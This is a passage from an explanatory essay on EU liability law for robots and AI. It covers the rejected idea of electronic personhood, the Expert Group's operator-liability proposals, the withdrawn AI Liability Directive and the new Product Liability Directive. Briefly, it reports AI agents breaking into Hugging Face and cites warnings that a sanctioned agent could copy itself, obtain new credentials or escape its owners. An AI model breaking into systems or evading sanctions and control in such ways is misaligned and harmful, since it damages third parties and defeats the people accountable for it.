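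Two years later, the Expert Group similarly concluded, in its finding 8, that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. The experts accepted that an electronic person could in theory have obligations but no rights, roughly as the Parliament's final wording suggested. They thought this would be useless in practice, because an electronic person would need assets to pay damages. Somebody would have to give the robot a fund, which would cap liability. Victims would then try to get round the cap by suing the people or companies behind the robot, which the experts called "piercing the electronic veil". Bryson and her co-authors give reason to think that many of these attempts would fail, since courts rarely look behind a legal person in this way.

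The experts illustrated the problem with a self-driving car that is liable instead of its operator. Accident victims receive money only if someone insures the car and pays the premiums, or gives the car enough assets. The experts added "(who?)" after each "someone". If the money falls short, the victims have a strong incentive to seek compensation from whoever benefits from the car. If the money matches what existing liability and insurance rules would provide, the car's legal personality is "a mere formality". Likewise, if the delivery robot has only €200,000, the pedestrian will look for someone else to sue. If it is fully insured, she receives what she would have received anyway.

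This is the best argument against the status, though it does not settle everything. The experts noted that some national strict liability rules also have caps, so caps are not unique to electronic persons. The argument also depends on existing rules paying the victim. Where they would not, the experts preferred new laws directed at individuals to a new kind of legal person. That seems right for the delivery robot, because lawmakers willing to require €800,000 of insurance can require it of the delivery company. Compulsory insurance is the first option in paragraph 59 and does not require an electronic person.

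### What more capable AI changes

The letter's complaint that people overvalued robots is less convincing now, because AI agents in 2026 act far more independently than those its signatories saw in 2018 and can do serious damage that nobody ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI, not its agents, over the break-in that November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The case shows whom the authorities pursue, but it is still pending, so the court has not yet decided who is liable.

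The arguments about money do not depend on how capable a robot is. A payment of €200,000 still leaves the pedestrian €600,000 short, and a producer that can lose only €20 per robot still will not spend €50 on a sensor. A robot's greater independence strengthens the Parliament's complaint about fault liability, but it supports strict liability at least as much as it supports electronic personhood.

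The objection that nobody can punish a machine depends more on the technology, since greater ability could make an agent easier to deter but also harder to catch. *Law at the Speed of AI* says the law is hard to enforce against AI systems because they do not yet have humanlike bodies or feelings. Leibo and colleagues cite the counterargument that the threat of a fine could deter an AI that owned property. But they also warn that an agent under sanctions could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owner of an indebted company may close it and open another.

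Better AI has also weakened one argument for personhood. Solum could set deterrence aside because the trustee he imagined was incapable of theft, although he conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit a crime on its own initiative. Since the Hugging Face break-in, that possibility looks more relevant than his assumption that the trustee could not steal.

Not all lawyers who take robots' new independence seriously favour electronic persons. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both legal personality for AI and the view that AI systems are "mere tools". They argue that liability must ultimately rest with humans or existing legal persons. The Parliament could therefore be right that autonomous robots are more than simple tools, and option (f) would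 still not follow.

This position is hardest to defend when nobody can find an agent's owner. The Expert Group held that even harm caused by fully autonomous technology can generally be attributed to risks for which existing persons are responsible, and that there was "currently" no need for a new legal status. That judgement would need reconsidering if many agents outlived or escaped their owners. Delivery robots are unlikely to create this problem, because someone has to charge them, repair them and collect payment from customers.

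## How the Commission responded, and the liability rules that followed

The Commission concentrated on which people and companies should pay for the damage robots cause, and it never proposed making robots electronic persons. By December 2026, its work on liability had led to one new directive and one abandoned proposal.

### The first replies

A Commission official welcomed the Parliament's initiative while it was still a committee report. In a speech the European Commission posted as *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017), the official said the initiative came "at the right time" and raised important questions for the EU.

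The Commission replied in writing on 16 May 2017, three months after the plenary vote. It announced that it would review the 1985 product liability directive and assess risk-based liability, but declined to create the robotics agency the Parliament had suggested. According to the National Law Review, it also planned certification and insurance schemes for self-driving cars and significant funding for research.

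Two weeks later, on 31 May 2017, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, trade unions and other groups, opposed any legal status for robots or AI systems because of the moral hazard. Its opinion, drafted by the Dutch lawyer Catelijne Muller, also rejected the comparison with companies, on the grounds that a human is always ultimately responsible for a company. This argument is weak, since shareholders do not ordinarily pay a company's debts. The moral hazard argument is much better, and the committee made it almost a year before the open letter.

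COMECE, the secretariat of the EU's Catholic bishops, also objected to paragraph 59(f) when the Commission consulted the public on the 1985 directive.

### Silence on personhood in April 2018

The Commission published its AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018, two weeks after the press reported the open letter. Nevejans had feared that the strategy might include legal personality for robots, but it does not mention the idea. One sentence acknowledges the Parliament's "wide-ranging recommendations" and the Economic and Social Committee's opinion, without repeating what either had said about personhood.

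The Commission accepted that robots posed a liability problem. It wrote that advanced robots might act in ways nobody had envisaged when they first went into operation, and that some rules might need review. It promised guidance on the 1985 directive and a report on gaps in the liability and safety rules, both by mid-2019.

Konstantinos Amoiridis, in Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood*, thought the strategy could be seen as a "blocking wall" to further discussion of electronic personhood, at least for now. That reads a lot into the strategy's omission of the idea, because the Commission had neither rejected it nor given any reason against it.

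The accompanying staff paper, the European Commission's *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018), also does not mention electronic personality. Commission staff instead applied existing law to examples. They reasoned that if a parcel drone falls on someone, most countries' aviation rules would make its operator strictly liable. Smart homes were harder, because if an application switches off a smoke detector to save power and the house burns down, the owner may struggle to show which of several companies' products failed.

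These examples suggest that a victim's chances of compensation depend less on how autonomous the machine is than on whether a strict liability rule already covers it. Someone hit by a wheeled delivery robot could have a weaker claim than someone hit by a delivery drone, because aviation law does not apply to the robot.

The staff also looked at the rules on animals, whose owners are often strictly liable because animals are unpredictable. This resembles Darling's comparison with cats, though here a human pays for the damage. The staff asked how an owner could avoid liability if a perfectly maintained robot still caused damage. They also raised compulsory insurance as a way to protect victims when the liable person is insolvent. They found the 1985 directive still adequate "to some extent", but were unsure how far it covered software. They passed these questions to the new Expert Group on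 liability and said that the paper made no political commitments.

### Van Wynsberghe and the High-Level Expert Group

Van Wynsberghe, the Foundation's president, was one of the 52 members of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission had said in its call for applications that this group would build on the liability experts' work, but the group reported five months before they did. In its policy recommendations of 26 June 2019, it urged lawmakers not to give AI systems or robots legal personality. It argued that this status would be inconsistent with human agency, accountability and responsibility, and would create a significant moral hazard.

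Muller was also a member of the group. In 2018 she founded ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, with van Wynsberghe and another member, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. This overlap may explain why the recommendation resembles the Economic and Social Committee's opinion so closely. The recommendation is also better evidence of van Wynsberghe's view on legal personality than her chapter on responsibility, but 52 people were responsible for it and the Foundation did not publish it.

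### What the liability experts recommended instead

The Commission set up the Expert Group on liability in March 2018, with one formation to work on the 1985 directive and another on new technologies. It asked the second formation whether existing liability rules suited AI, robots and connected devices, and what to change if they did not. The experts could recommend changes to national as well as EU law, but only on liability outside contracts. They held ten meetings between June 2018 and May 2019, and their report came out in November 2019.

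The report carries a notice that it reflects only its authors' views. Dirk Staudenmayer, who headed the contract law unit in the Commission's justice department, repeated this to the Parliament's legal affairs committee on 9 January 2020. According to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, an industry association's account of the meeting, he said the Commission still had no position.

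The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies found legal personality unnecessary for liability and focused on the operator, the person who controls a technology's risk and benefits from its use. The experts wanted operators to be strictly liable for technology used in non-private places that may typically cause significant harm. They had in mind machines of a certain weight and speed, such as cars, drones and delivery robots. They were less inclined to include factory and surgical robots, because these put few people at risk and other rules already protect the workers and patients. They did not think a technology's novelty alone justified strict liability.

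A robot can have more than one operator. The delivery company might decide where its robot goes, while a software company continuously updates its maps and driving software. The experts would make whichever company has more control over the risk strictly liable. They preferred that lawmakers name the liable operator in advance, so that an injured pedestrian would not have to work out which company had more control before suing.

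Producers would remain liable for defects that appear after sale, as long as they still control the updates. The experts also wanted to abolish the development risk defence, which lets a producer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The maker of a robot that learns a dangerous short cut after sale might try to use this defence, so removing it would have addressed much of the Parliament's worry about unpredictable robots.

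The proposals on evidence are just as important for the pedestrian. Producers would have to build in logging where the records are essential to working out what happened and the cost is proportionate. If the delivery robot kept no log, or the company refused her reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the missing data would have helped her prove, unless the company rebutted it. An operator who paid compensation because the robot had no logging could recover the money from the producer. The burden of proof would also shift when someone had broken a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

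The experts wrote that compulsory insurance may be more suitable when potential harm is more frequent or severe and operators are less able to pay for it. That would fit a delivery start-up with few assets, but it is not a recommendation to insure every robot. Eurosmart made their position sound firmer by writing that they wanted strict liability "coupled with mandatory insurance" for high-risk applications.

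Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the experts for covering too many different technologies and for relying more on rules of evidence than on substantive rules. They also objected to the complete exclusion of electronic personhood and warned that separating high-risk from low-risk applications could create legal uncertainty. The warning seems justified, because the experts did not say how heavy or fast a delivery robot must be before its operator becomes strictly liable.

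### How much the open letter mattered

The Expert Group cited the open letter in a footnote to support its statement that the Parliament's proposal had proved "highly controversial" even in tentative form. The experts therefore knew about the letter and treated it as evidence of a dispute, but the footnote does not show that it persuaded them. Their main objection was that an electronic person would need assets, whereas the signatories had written about human rights and about exaggerated claims made for robots.

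The timing of the Commission's strategy is also weak evidence of the letter's influence. The strategy left out electronic personality two weeks after the letter became news, but the Commission had not supported the idea before then. The German engineering industry, the bishops and the Economic and Social Committee had also objected before Nevejans began writing the letter. The letter probably made the proposal more embarrassing to revive. Showing that it changed the Commission's plans would require evidence such as an earlier draft of the strategy that included legal personality.

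### The Parliament drops the idea

In January 2020, Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments' regarding liability* said the Commission might "turn a deaf ear" to the previous Parliament's calls for robot personality. The European Commission published its promised liability report on 19 February, more than half a year late. It called the EU's safety and product liability framework robust and reliable, but said AI and robotics were changing many products. It asked for views on easing the burden of proof and on combining strict liability with insurance for the riskiest uses of AI.

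The Parliament itself abandoned electronic personhood that autumn. On 20 October 2020, members voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, for a resolution on civil liability for AI by Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat. It states that AI systems do not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The Parliament now thought that someone could nearly always be found to pay, whereas in 2017 it had thought that the traditional rules might fail to identify who must.

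Voss's resolution came with a draft regulation that would have made operators of listed high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. The Parliament had kept the insurance from paragraph 59 but dropped electronic personhood. The draft capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million. If delivery robots were on the list, the pedestrian with €800,000 in losses would have recovered the full amount. If they were not, the operator would still have been liable unless it proved that it was not at fault.

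### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission responded on 28 September 2022 with two proposals, one to replace the 1985 directive and the other for an AI Liability Directive. The second was much more modest than Voss's draft. It kept fault liability and was meant to make it easier to connect fault to the damage.

Even if the pedestrian proved that the delivery company had carelessly failed to supervise the robot, she might be unable to show that better supervision would have stopped it from learning the short cut. Under the proposal, a court could presume this causal link if it was reasonably likely that the carelessness had influenced the robot's behaviour. The court could also order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. But she would still have had to prove the carelessness. The Commission put off any decision on strict liability and compulsory insurance until a review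 several years later.

EU governments and the Parliament never agreed on the text. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Voss, who was steering the proposal through the Parliament, opposed the withdrawal. The proposal would have given the pedestrian some help with evidence, but not a claim against a careful operator.

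### The new Product Liability Directive

The other proposal became law as Directive 2024/2853, which entered into force on 8 December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Germany's cabinet approved its implementing bill in December 2025. A directive binds states rather than companies, so if a country misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot sue a producer under the directive alone.

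The directive ends the doubt about software, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, by treating it as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a robot it sells is still liable for the robot.

An injured person can sue the manufacturer, the maker of a defective component, or anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, she can sue the company that stored and shipped the product. Distributors and online marketplaces can be liable in narrower circumstances. A delivery company that only uses a robot is not on this list.

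Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This addresses the problem of the self-taught short cut. Manufacturers are also liable for defects caused by software updates under their control, or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety, much as the Expert Group had recommended.

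The burden of proof stays with the injured person, as under the 1985 directive. But if she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records showing that it considered a €50 sensor and left it off. The court must presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered; or
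- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If she proves a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules help with opaque AI systems, because the pedestrian does not have to work out why the robot took its route. But if the robot did exactly what it had learned to do, its maker could argue that there was no obvious malfunction for her to rely on. She would probably do better to argue that a robot which learns to drive at pedestrians is not as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

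Lawmakers kept the development risk defence against the Expert Group's advice, although member states can restrict it in some cases. A manufacturer might therefore argue that nobody could have discovered the robot's tendency to learn dangerous routes. The preamble's sentence on unexpected behaviour weighs against that argument, and courts will have to decide how to reconcile it with the defence.

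### What the new rules leave uncovered

A delivery robot with no defect may still hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van too late for any robot of its kind to stop. The pedestrian then has no product liability claim, and any claim against the delivery company depends on national law. According to the European Commission staff paper, Italian law makes people strictly liable for objects in their custody, and Hungary has strict liability for dangerous activities. Where no such rule covers the robot, the pedestrian has to prove fault. The operator liability that the Expert Group and the Parliament both wanted would have reduced these national differences, but the EU has not enacted it.

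The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for business property and data. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. An investor who lost money because of an AI trading agent, for example, would need another legal ground for a claim. The 1985 directive will continue to apply to robots on the market by 9 December 2026, some of which will be in use for years.

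The directive also does not require producers to carry insurance, so the pedestrian could still win her case against a bankrupt start-up and collect nothing. Member states may, but need not, set up compensation schemes for people in her position.
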